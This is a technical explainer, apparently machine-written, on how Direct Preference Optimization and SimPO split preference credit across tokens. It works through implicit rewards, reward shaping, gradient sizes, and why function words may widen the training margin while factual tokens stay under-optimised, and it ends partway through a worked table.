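# Token-level reward in preference optimisation: why function words can absorb credit while factual tokens stay under-optimised

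## Preference training and the score it gives each token

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes the language model more likely to write answers like the preferred one. Developers usually apply it after a model has learned to predict text and been trained on example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely adopted version, known as DPO.

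The rater judges a whole answer, but the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training can only change the probability of each token given the text before it, so it has to turn one judgment into many small adjustments, and the judgment doesn't show which tokens were responsible for it. Machine-learning researchers call this problem credit assignment. It is awkward in language because most tokens in a factual sentence are not facts, and any credit assigned to the grammar reduces the credit left for the facts.

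Take the prompt "Where and when was Marie Curie born?" and two answers:

- Chosen: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867.
- Rejected: Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867.

The prompt and the two answers form a preference pair. If each word and the full stop count as one token each (real systems often split names and numbers into several), each answer has nine tokens, and eight of them match. "Was" and both occurrences of "in" are function words, which serve a grammatical role and carry little content. "Warsaw", "Paris" and "1867" are factual tokens, which determine whether the sentence is true. A rater who knows the answer chooses between the two based only on the city.

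### From a verdict to a loss

DPO starts from a statistical model of the rater. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assigns each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward. The probability that the rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

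Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons. It then trains the language model, called the policy, to earn a high reward while a penalty of strength β holds it near a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the policy before this stage of training. Mathematicians had already solved that penalised problem. The best policy is

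$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer and is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues read this formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes $\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and since both answers in a pair have the same prompt, the $Z(x)$ term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains needs no reward model:

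$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_w = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference pairs, and $\hat r_l$ is the same expression for the rejected answer. Each $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of an answer, which is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and the reference model's. The margin is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, and training increases it.

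Tokens enter through the chain rule of probability. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \hat r_t, \qquad \hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens, and $q_t$ is the reference model's probability for the same token. The term $\hat r_t$ is the implicit reward of a single token. Recent methods such as *TLRS-DPO* (2026) still start from this sum, in which no token has its own coefficient. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) makes this explicit with a general version that puts a factor $c_t$ in front of every term and reduces to standard DPO when every factor is 1.

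Equal weights do not mean equal contributions. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has moved the probabilities in the Curie pair as follows (the figures are invented for illustration):

| Token | Reference model | Policy | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warsaw | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.069 |
| in, after Warsaw | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.010 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.110 |
| in, after Paris | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.011 |

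If the probabilities of the year and the full stop have not changed, the margin is about 0.2, and the later "in" contributes a tenth of it. The opening words "Marie Curie was born in" contribute nothing, whatever their probabilities, because they follow identical text in both answers and their terms cancel. A function word can contribute to the margin only after the answers diverge, when the same word appears in two different contexts. Most real pairs diverge within a few words, so function words can contribute to it through most of each answer.

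Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the score. Their method drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability of the answer:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is again $-\log\sigma$ of the chosen score minus the rejected score, but with a target margin γ subtracted inside the brackets, so the chosen score has to exceed the rejected one by a set amount. Part of the motive was that DPO's score depends on a reference model, which isn't used when the trained model generates text. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. They average over tokens to correct for length. A long answer has a lower total log-probability because it has more terms, so with a plain sum the model must inflate the probabilities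 of a longer chosen answer to give it the higher score. When they removed the division by length, the model drifted towards longer and worse text.

SimPO also gives every token in an answer the same weight, but that weight is $1/|y|$, so a city name counts about eleven times as much in a nine-token answer as in a hundred-token one. SimPO scores each token by its probability under the policy, whereas DPO scores it by how much that probability has changed from the reference. If the policy and reference both give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.3, DPO scores it at zero, while SimPO with β = 2 scores it at −0.27 in the nine-token answer.

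### The token-by-token derivation

The 2023 derivation treats a complete answer as a single choice, and the sum over tokens comes only from the chain rule of probability, so nothing so far justifies interpreting an individual $\hat r_t$. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives a second derivation that starts from tokens.

They describe writing as a sequence of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. Every step may earn a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the Bradley-Terry model now compares the sums of these rewards. Two further quantities come from reinforcement learning. The value $V^*(s)$ measures how much reward the best policy can still expect from a given prefix, after the penalty for leaving the reference model. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same forecast once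 the token $a$ is fixed. They obey

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = e^{(Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t))/\beta}$$

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

and substituting one into the other gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

At the optimum, a token's implicit reward is its immediate reward plus the change it makes to the value of the prefix, meaning how well the answer is expected to go from there. This quantity is called the advantage in reinforcement learning. When the implicit rewards are summed over a whole answer, the value of each intermediate prefix is added once and subtracted once, so the only value left is that of the prompt. Both answers share the prompt, so its value cancels when they are compared, which gives the DPO loss again.

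When all the reward arrives at the end, as it does when a reward model scores finished answers, the equation reduces a token's log-ratio to the change in forecast that the token causes. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) derives the same form. In the Curie answer, "Warsaw" raises the forecast and "Paris" lowers it. If the rater cares only about the birthplace, the forecast stays the same after the city, so the following "in" gets an implicit reward of exactly zero. A function word would get a nonzero reward only if it changed what was likely to come next. In the ideal case, DPO therefore assigns credit roughly where a careful reader would.

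The ideal case requires the rater to follow the Bradley-Terry model on summed token rewards. Both answers must start from the same prompt and finish with an end marker, after which there is no further reward. The process must also form a tree, which it does because appending tokens never leads back to an earlier state. These conditions are mild. It is harder to ensure that $\pi^*$ is the actual optimum, because training produces a network fitted to a finite set of comparisons. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) describes what may happen when the optimum lies outside the set of policies a network can represent. The objective may be flat, have several best solutions far apart, or favour one that fits the preferences well but yields a worse policy. The paper offers no theorem for that situation. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) raises a related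 objection, that DPO ties a token's reward to the probability of generating it, although in a poorly trained policy a high probability need not mean a high reward.

Rafailov and colleagues examined the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model after DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary about a job offer of 38k and changed it to mention 250k and a management position. The implicit rewards identified the two planted errors and barely changed elsewhere. This is encouraging, but they present it as a qualitative check on a few examples. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which promotes a rival method, gives a less encouraging example. On a question about sorting numbers, DPO gave lower rewards to some wrong tokens, such as a misplaced "13", but otherwise spread nearly uniform rewards over the answer. The examples in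 these two papers don't measure how often DPO assigns credit to the right tokens.

In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) turn the derivation into a theorem. They assume that an answer's reward is a sum of token rewards. Under that assumption and the Bradley-Terry model, they prove that DPO yields an optimal estimate of a token-level reward function proportional to $\log \frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}$. They build on this result with a method called SePO, which trains on only the highest-scoring tokens in chosen answers and the lowest-scoring tokens in rejected ones.

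In the proof, Yang and colleagues rearrange the equation above to get the token reward as the log-ratio plus $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$. When they add these up over the answer, the value terms collapse to $V^*(s_1)$, the value of the prompt, which cancels between the two answers. They then read the log-ratio as the token's reward. Dropping the value terms does not affect the comparison of summed rewards, but it does matter for an individual token, because there the terms do not cancel. The theorem establishes only that there is "another" token reward function that adds up correctly, which may not be the one the rater had in mind.

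### Why the split is not unique

Many token reward functions add up correctly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to move between them. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to each step the potential after it minus the potential before it:

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Researchers call this potential-based shaping. Over a complete sequence the additions telescope, meaning the intermediate potentials cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, only the potentials of the first and last states then change the total. If both are zero, the total stays the same.

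The Curie answers can be shortened to three tokens each, "Warsaw in 1867" and "Paris in 1867". Suppose the rater's reward is assigned entirely to the city token, with +1 for "Warsaw" and −1 for "Paris". Suppose also that the potential is −1 after "Warsaw", +1 after "Paris", and zero everywhere else.

| Token | Original reward | Potential before | Potential after | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
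| Warsaw | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| in | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1867 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, chosen | +1 | | | +1 |
| Paris | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| in | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1867 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, rejected | −1 | | | −1 |

The preposition now has all of the reward and the city has none. Each answer's total is unchanged, so the rater still prefers Warsaw 88% of the time and the best policy is the same. We therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts by comparing whole answers, however many comparisons we collect.

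For language, any redistribution of reward across tokens that preserves the total for every finished answer is a case of shaping. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix, so one can define the potential at that prefix as the difference between the running totals of the two token reward functions. If the functions agree on the total for every finished answer, this difference returns to zero at the end, and the potential is valid. *RED* (2024) concludes from the same flexibility that DPO can implicitly perform any type of reward redistribution, and suggests that this may help explain why DPO works. But this flexibility is not evidence that DPO produces any particular allocation.

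*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited comparisons of complete sequences determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping and arbitrary values for steps that never occur. Comparisons of fragments remove this ambiguity, because comparing a single step with an empty sequence fixes that step's reward. The result depends on unlimited data and on raters whose errors follow the assumed formula exactly. Standard preference datasets contain no such fragments.

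Given a policy and a reference model, every $\hat r_t$ has one definite value, so implicit rewards are not arbitrary numbers. Zhao and colleagues defend their use on that ground, claiming only that they are a reproducible convention. The three-token example supports this. Let β be 1 and let the reference model split its probability evenly between the two cities. The optimal policy gives Warsaw 88%, for an implicit reward of +0.57, and Paris 12%, for −1.43. The word "in" gets zero. These values are the same whether the underlying reward was on the city or on the preposition, because the log-ratio depends on where the forecast changed.

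The log-ratio does not measure a token's importance. If the rater stays the same but the reference model already gives Warsaw 90%, Warsaw's implicit reward falls to +0.09. The name matters just as much to the rater, but the policy has little room to raise its probability. A slightly negative reward does not necessarily mark a bad token either, because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the implicit reward averaged over text from the reference model must be negative whenever the policy differs from that model. The ranking of tokens also changes during training. Zhao and colleagues followed a DPO run and found limited overlap between the fifth of tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in training and the fifth at the end.

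Shaping aside, the DPO loss also leaves open which tokens get the credit, because on a single training pair it depends only on the margin. If the other terms stay fixed, doubling the probability of "in" after "Warsaw" lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling the probability of "Warsaw", but only the second change makes the policy better at answering the question. Other pairs in the data may rule out the useless change, or properties of the network may favour one of the two. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives some cause for concern. It finds that implicit reward models rely more on superficial token-level cues than explicit ones, which compute the score from the network's internal representations through an added layer. This difference can arise even when both use the same data, loss and underlying language model.

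### Four meanings of credit

The literature uses "credit" loosely. SePO's theorem concerns a token's reward, while *Se-DPO* uses "token credit" for the factor $c_t$ that multiplies that reward. A claim that function words take credit from facts could refer to either of these or to two other quantities, and evidence for the claim in one sense often doesn't support it in the others.

The implicit reward $\hat r_t$ measures how far training has moved a token's probability. At the first step, the policy equals the reference model, so the reward is zero for every token.

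The gradient determines how the next update will change the model. For one pair, in DPO, it is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the two answers. The factor in front is the same for all tokens in the pair. It is large when the model ranks the answers wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows, so it sets how hard the pair pushes without favouring any word. Differences between tokens come from the individual gradients, and these are very unequal. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, measured them in ten sampled sentences with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found a long tail, in which a few tokens, mostly ones the model had considered unlikely, produced most of the signal.

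The weight is the coefficient in the loss, which is 1 in DPO and $1/|y|$ in SimPO. The designer chooses it, and it does not depend on which words the response contains.

The remaining meaning is the token's effect on the human judgement, that is, whether the verdict would have been different with another token in its place. At the first step of DPO training on the full Curie pair, the four look like this:

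| Token | Implicit reward | Gradient | Weight | Effect on the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| in, before the city | 0 | cancels between the answers | 1 | none |
| Warsaw / Paris | 0 | raises Warsaw, lowers Paris | 1 | decides it |
| in, after the city | 0 | cancels only in part | 1 | none |
| 1867 | 0 | cancels only in part | 1 | none here, but a wrong year could reverse it |

Only the last column concerns what the rater wanted, and DPO has no direct access to it. Yang and colleagues approximated it by asking GPT-4 to assign rewards to individual tokens in 1,000 samples. In the chosen answers of an instruction-following dataset, 35.6% of the tokens held 80% of the reward. GPT-4's marks are a substitute for human judgement, and GPT-4 still had to divide a verdict on the whole answer among its tokens. A cleaner test is to replace one token and ask the rater again. The Curie pair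 differs by one such replacement, but training pairs rarely do. For some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues had the model write five answers to each prompt and a scoring model pick the best and the worst. Two answers made that way can differ in dozens of places.

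## How a word's predictability affects its reward and its gradient

Many of those places hold function words, which a language model can usually predict easily. If "of" already has a probability of 0.95, training can hardly make it more likely, and its gradient is small. A single function word therefore seems unlikely to absorb much credit, but an answer contains many of them, so their combined effect matters more.

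### Why function words are easy to predict

Linguists call function words a closed class because English hardly ever gains a new preposition or article, though it gains new nouns every year. A few very common words therefore fill most of the slots that grammar reserves for function words. A reader can expect "in" after "Marie Curie was born" without knowing anything about Curie.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, so a predictable word has low surprisal. In *Average surprisal of parts-of-speech*, Kermes and Teich compared the surprisal of different parts of speech in two collections of older English, one of scientific papers from 1665 to 1869 and one of mixed texts from 1710 to 1920. Function words had lower average surprisal than nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in both collections, but they also differed from one another. In the scientific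 papers, prepositions had a sharp peak at very low surprisal, which Kermes and Teich attribute to "of" in long noun phrases. Modal verbs such as "can" and "must" had high average surprisal for function words.

People guess in a similar way. In *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, Luke and Christianson (2016) had 470 people guess each next word in 55 short passages, collecting about 40 guesses per word. Only 5% of content words (nouns, verbs and other words that carry most of the meaning) were highly predictable, but grammatical information was highly predictable even when the word itself was not. Knowing the word class leaves a handful of likely candidates if the next word is a preposition, but thousands if it is a noun.

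*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested what a language model needs to make such predictions by removing information about parts of speech from the internal representations of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. BERT's word-prediction score fell by 74 points for conjunctions and 66 for determiners (words such as "the" and "a"), but by only 9 for nouns and 7 for numbers. So BERT relied heavily on grammar to predict function words, and much less to predict numbers. BERT can read the text on both sides of a gap, so the result applies only loosely to models that write from left to right.

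### How early a model settles on each kind of word

More direct evidence comes from models of that second kind. They pass text through a sequence of layers, and the last layer produces the probabilities that the model uses. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) examines what the earlier layers would have predicted. It uses TunedLens, a probe that learns a linear conversion for each layer to turn that layer's output into a ranking of possible next tokens.

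Gupta and colleagues studied four open models. They cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points, had each model predict the next word, and sorted the predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 passages for each class. They then found the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners reached first rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at nearly layer 20. Prepositions and punctuation also reached first rank much earlier than the content words. At layer 10, the top-ranked token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark.

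Part of this head start comes from a default guess in the early layers. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia's text, yet Pythia's first layer ranked one of them first for more than 75% of the passages. Later layers changed about 80% of those guesses. "The" can therefore reach first rank early because early layers rank it first almost regardless of the passage. To allow for this, Gupta and colleagues also recorded when each token reached a given rank and stayed there, and found the same ordering of word classes. The default also seems to come from the model rather than the probe, because "the" was still the second most frequent guess in the early layers after they cut its influence on the probe's training by a factor of 1,000.

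Factual answers took more layers. For factual questions that the model answered correctly, a one-token answer first reached the top rank at around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3. When the answer had several tokens, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 25 in both models, and the rest did so at earlier layers. In Pythia's three-token answers, the averages for the first, second and third tokens were layers 27, 20 and 12. Later tokens can be easy to predict from earlier ones, as "City" is after "New York".

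This last result shows that confident tokens are not always function words, since the later pieces of a name can be confident tokens too. In written-out reasoning, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found low entropy on word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions, and the highest entropy on words linking one step to the next. The layer results don't cover conjunctions as a class, so they include no figure for "and". They also measure rank, whereas reward is calculated from probability, and a first-ranked token might have a probability of 0.95 or 0.3.

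Very high probabilities are common enough to matter. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that as models get more context, a distinct group of positions emerges where the next token is almost perfectly predictable. The study doesn't sort these positions by word class, but the other evidence makes it reasonable to expect many function words among them. The 0.95 used here is an example probability for a confident token, not a measured average for function words.

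### The ceiling on a confident token's reward

Let $q$ be a token's probability under the reference model and $p$ its probability under the policy. DPO gives it an implicit reward of $\beta\log(p/q)$. No probability can exceed 1, so

$$\beta \log \frac{p}{q} \;\le\; \beta \log \frac{1}{q}$$

A token that starts with a probability of 0.95 can gain at most $\ln(1/0.95)$, or about 0.05, before multiplication by β. A factual token that starts at 0.05 can gain up to 3.00, about 58 times as much. With β at 0.1, the maximum rewards are 0.005 and 0.30.

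A token's log-ratio falls without limit as its probability approaches zero. If the confident token falls from 0.95 to 0.475, its log-ratio drops by 0.69, more than thirteen times the most it could have gained. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared token probabilities before and after DPO and found that a small share of tokens changed greatly. With a weak penalty for leaving the reference model, some tokens had an average log-probability change of −10, which corresponds to a probability about 22,000 times lower. An upward change of that size is possible only for a token that starts with a probability below 0.00005.

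*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* warns that the reference model can lead to outliers in DPO's token rewards. Because of the ceiling, large positive outliers can occur only on tokens to which the reference model gave a low probability, while large negative ones can occur on any token.

In SimPO a token's score is proportional to the log of its probability, $\log p$, so it can never exceed zero. The logarithm is −0.05 at a probability of 0.95, close to that maximum, and −3.00 at a probability of 0.05. Function words that the model predicts with high probability therefore have some of the highest token scores in an answer before preference training begins.

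A high reward on a confidently predicted word therefore means different things in SimPO and DPO. In SimPO, such words get high reward almost by definition, so function words score highly even before training. In DPO, every token's reward starts at zero, and a positive reward on "of" means that training has made "of" more likely in that context.

Predictable words have SimPO scores close to zero, the maximum, in both the chosen and rejected answers, so they add little directly to the difference between the two. They can still affect it through the average. Take an answer with one factual token at probability 0.05 and eight function words at 0.95. Its average log-probability is −0.38. Adding twenty more function words at 0.95 raises the average to −0.15. If the longer version is chosen and the shorter one rejected, the chosen answer starts with a lead of 0.45 at β = 2, even though the factual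 token is equally likely in both.

### Why a confident token has a small gradient

The size of a token's gradient depends on the numbers from which the model computes its probabilities. For every token $j$ in its vocabulary, the last layer produces a raw score $z_j$, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If $y$ is the token that appears in the answer, its log-probability is

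$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad \text{for } j \neq y$$

To make $y$ more likely, then, training raises its logit in proportion to the probability it still lacks, and lowers every rival in proportion to the probability that the rival holds. The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of these pushes, measures the total:

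$$(1-p_y) + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j = 2(1-p_y)$$

The two parts are equal because the rivals together hold exactly the probability that $y$ lacks. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, derive this result in the course of building a method for weighting tokens. It puts a number on how little a confident token contributes:

| Probability of the token | Most its log-probability can gain | Gradient norm at the logits |
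| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A token with probability 0.05 has a gradient nineteen times as large as that of a token with probability 0.95. This was a problem for Dutulescu and colleagues, who wanted a single direction to represent everything a chosen answer supports. If they had simply summed the token gradients, a few surprising tokens would have determined the result. They therefore divided each token's gradient by $2(1-p)$ so that high-probability tokens would count too.

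*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applied a similar formula to 1.18 million tokens from a distillation run, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. In this setting, the gradient at the logits also depends on how much the two models disagree about the token. Tokens to which the student gave a low probability accounted for a larger share of the summed gradient norms, and the largest disagreements were also concentrated among these tokens.

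### From the logits to the weights

Training changes the model's weights, which changes the logits. The Jacobian, a matrix of how much each logit changes with each weight, relates the gradient with respect to the logits to the gradient with respect to the weights. A small logit gradient could still produce a large change in the weights if the Jacobian is large for that token.

In the final layer, the logits are a weight matrix multiplied by a vector $h$ that represents the text so far. The length of the gradient for that matrix is the length of $h$ times the Euclidean length of the logit gradient. If $h$ has a similar length at every position, tokens with high predicted probability have small gradients in this matrix too.

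*ProFit* (2026), a study of training on example answers, proves a lower bound on the gradient over all the network's weights. If the Jacobian has full row rank and its smallest singular value (the least it can stretch a vector) is at least γ, this gradient has length at least $\gamma(1-p)$. A lower bound near zero still allows a confident token to have a large gradient, so the theorem doesn't support the paper's claim that less probable tokens are guaranteed to produce larger gradients. An upper bound from the same algebra does limit a confident token's gradient. The Euclidean length of the logit gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}(1-p)$, so the length of the gradient over the weights is at most that amount times the Jacobian's largest singular value. As the probability approaches 1, the gradient must vanish unless the Jacobian grows to compensate.

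*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that during reinforcement learning, the size of a token's gradient over all of a model's weights was roughly proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Yoon and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between confidence and gradient size in preference training.

### Sixty small shifts against one large one

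A single function word that the model already predicts confidently can gain almost no reward and produces only a weak update. Function words can still absorb credit collectively because there are many of them.

Suppose a chosen answer contains sixty function words, and training raises each from a probability of 0.90 to 0.93. It also contains one factual token, which goes from 0.05 to 0.10. The figures are invented, but the sums are not sensitive to small changes in them:

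$$60 \times \ln\frac{0.93}{0.90} \approx 1.97, \qquad \ln\frac{0.10}{0.05} \approx 0.69$$

The model has doubled the probability of the fact and barely changed that of any function word. It takes about twenty-one of these small shifts to match the large one, but the answer has enough function words that they account for 74% of the total increase in the log-ratio. At β = 0.1, they add 0.197 to the answer's implicit reward and the fact adds 0.069.

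The ceiling doesn't prevent this. A word at a probability of 0.90 can gain only about 0.1, but sixty such words could gain 6.3 in total if they all became certain, about twice the 3.0 that the factual token could gain.

The example's ratio of sixty function words to one fact is high. Luke and Christianson's passages contained 956 determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and pronouns and 682 nouns, or about 43 nouns for every sixty of these function words. Not every noun states a fact that the verdict depends on, but an informative answer will often contain several that do. Three factual tokens that each doubled in probability would add 2.08 and slightly outweigh the sixty function words. The example therefore fits best where a long answer depends on a single name or date, and fits poorly where the answer is a short list of facts.

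### When small gradients add up

The gradients allow a similar count. At the starting probabilities, each function word has a norm of 0.2 and the factual token has a norm of 1.9, so the sums are

$$60 \times 2(1-0.90) = 12, \qquad 2(1-0.05) = 1.9$$

These sums describe the total push on the logits exactly, because each position in the answer has its own logits. They give only an upper bound for the weights, which all positions share, because one token's gradient may increase a weight while another's decreases it, so that the two partly cancel. By the triangle inequality, the length of the summed gradient is at most the sum of the individual lengths, and the two are equal only when all the gradients point the same way. Dutulescu and colleagues built their method around such interactions, using the inner product of two gradients to tell whether they reinforce or counteract each other.

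How much cancels makes an enormous difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the gradients over the weights have the same relative lengths as the norms at the logits. If all sixty function-word gradients point the same way, their joint length is 12. If they are all at right angles, the joint length is only $0.2\sqrt{60}$, or about 1.5, which is less than the single factual token's 1.9. More generally, if $\rho$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of them, the length is

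$$0.2\sqrt{60 + 60 \cdot 59\,\rho}$$

This reaches 1.9 when $\rho$ is just under 0.01 and 4.1 when $\rho$ is 0.1. The function words therefore need a common tendency to outweigh the fact in the update, but a slight one is enough.

The analysis so far has covered one answer, but DPO subtracts the rejected answer's gradients from the chosen answer's. If both answers use "of" sixty times in similar phrases, those words' gradients largely cancel, even if they point in similar directions within each answer. Rewards can cancel too. If sixty function words in the rejected answer also rise in probability from 0.90 to 0.93, they cancel the 1.97 that the chosen answer's function words contributed, and the margin again depends on the factual token.

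Small shifts on function words can add up to a larger margin only if the contexts of those words differ consistently between chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers might, for instance, share a more formal style that calls for different constructions. Without a consistent difference, the shifts in the log-ratio would raise the margin about as often as they lower it. Sixty shifts of 0.033 with random signs typically add up to about 0.25 in either direction, much less than the 0.69 from the fact.

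### Falls in the rejected answer

Large falls in probability can have the same effect with far fewer tokens. Lowering a token's log-probability in the rejected answer increases the margin as much as raising one by the same amount in the chosen answer, and a log-probability can fall without limit. A rejected function word that drops from 0.90 to 0.45 adds 0.69 to the margin, as much as doubling the probability of the factual token. Six function words that each drop from 0.90 to 0.80 add slightly more in total.

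A confidently predicted function word in a rejected answer starts with a small gradient, but the gradient grows if training keeps pushing the word's probability down. As the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the gradient norm grows from 0.20 to 1.10. For a function word in a chosen answer, the norm shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14 as the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.93, so each further push is weaker. The fall in the rejected word's probability eventually slows because the factor that multiplies every gradient in the pair shrinks as the margin grows.

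Implicit rewards often fall on chosen answers too. When Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO on Reddit summaries, the chosen answers' implicit rewards decreased if the model had first been trained on those answers, but stayed above zero if that stage was skipped. The decrease is expected because implicit rewards average below zero on text from the reference model, and the first stage teaches that model to write like the chosen answers. These results are for whole answers, so some function words may well have gained reward while the totals fell. But when the chosen answers' rewards fall, the margin can grow only if the rejected answers' rewards fall further, so a search for function words that absorb credit has to include those that lost probability in the rejected answers.

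## How training can rank answers correctly without learning the facts

DPO multiplies all the token gradients in a pair by the same number, which falls as the margin between the chosen and rejected answers grows. A function word can widen the margin by gaining probability in the chosen answer or losing it in the rejected one, and this weakens the next update to every other token in the pair. If non-factual tokens widen the margin enough, training on the pair can almost stop before the probabilities of the factual tokens have changed much.

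### The factor that all tokens share

For a pair with margin $m$, the shared factor is $\sigma(-m)$, which is also the probability the fitted Bradley-Terry model gives to the wrong ranking. Every pair starts with a margin of 0, so its factor starts at 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes.

| Margin | Shared factor | Compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 100% |
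| 1 | 0.269 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.119 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1% |

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving very common tokens out of the score. It splits the margin into a part $h$ from the common tokens and a part $k$ from the rest. The factor that scales the update is $\sigma(-k-h)$ when every token is scored and $\sigma(-k)$ when the common tokens are left out. The same split works for facts if $k$ is the part of the margin from factual tokens and $h$ is the rest. A positive $h$ then shrinks the update to the facts, and a negative $h$ enlarges it.

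Suppose each update adds $\sigma(-m)$ to the factual part and three times as much to the rest, roughly the ratio in the earlier example of sixty function words and one fact. The table compares this case with a pair in which only the facts contribute.

| Update | Factor, all tokens | Factual part afterwards | Factor, facts alone | Factual part afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
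| 2 | 0.119 | 0.62 | 0.378 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 0.70 | 0.294 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.058 | 0.75 | 0.237 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.80 | 0.197 | 1.60 |

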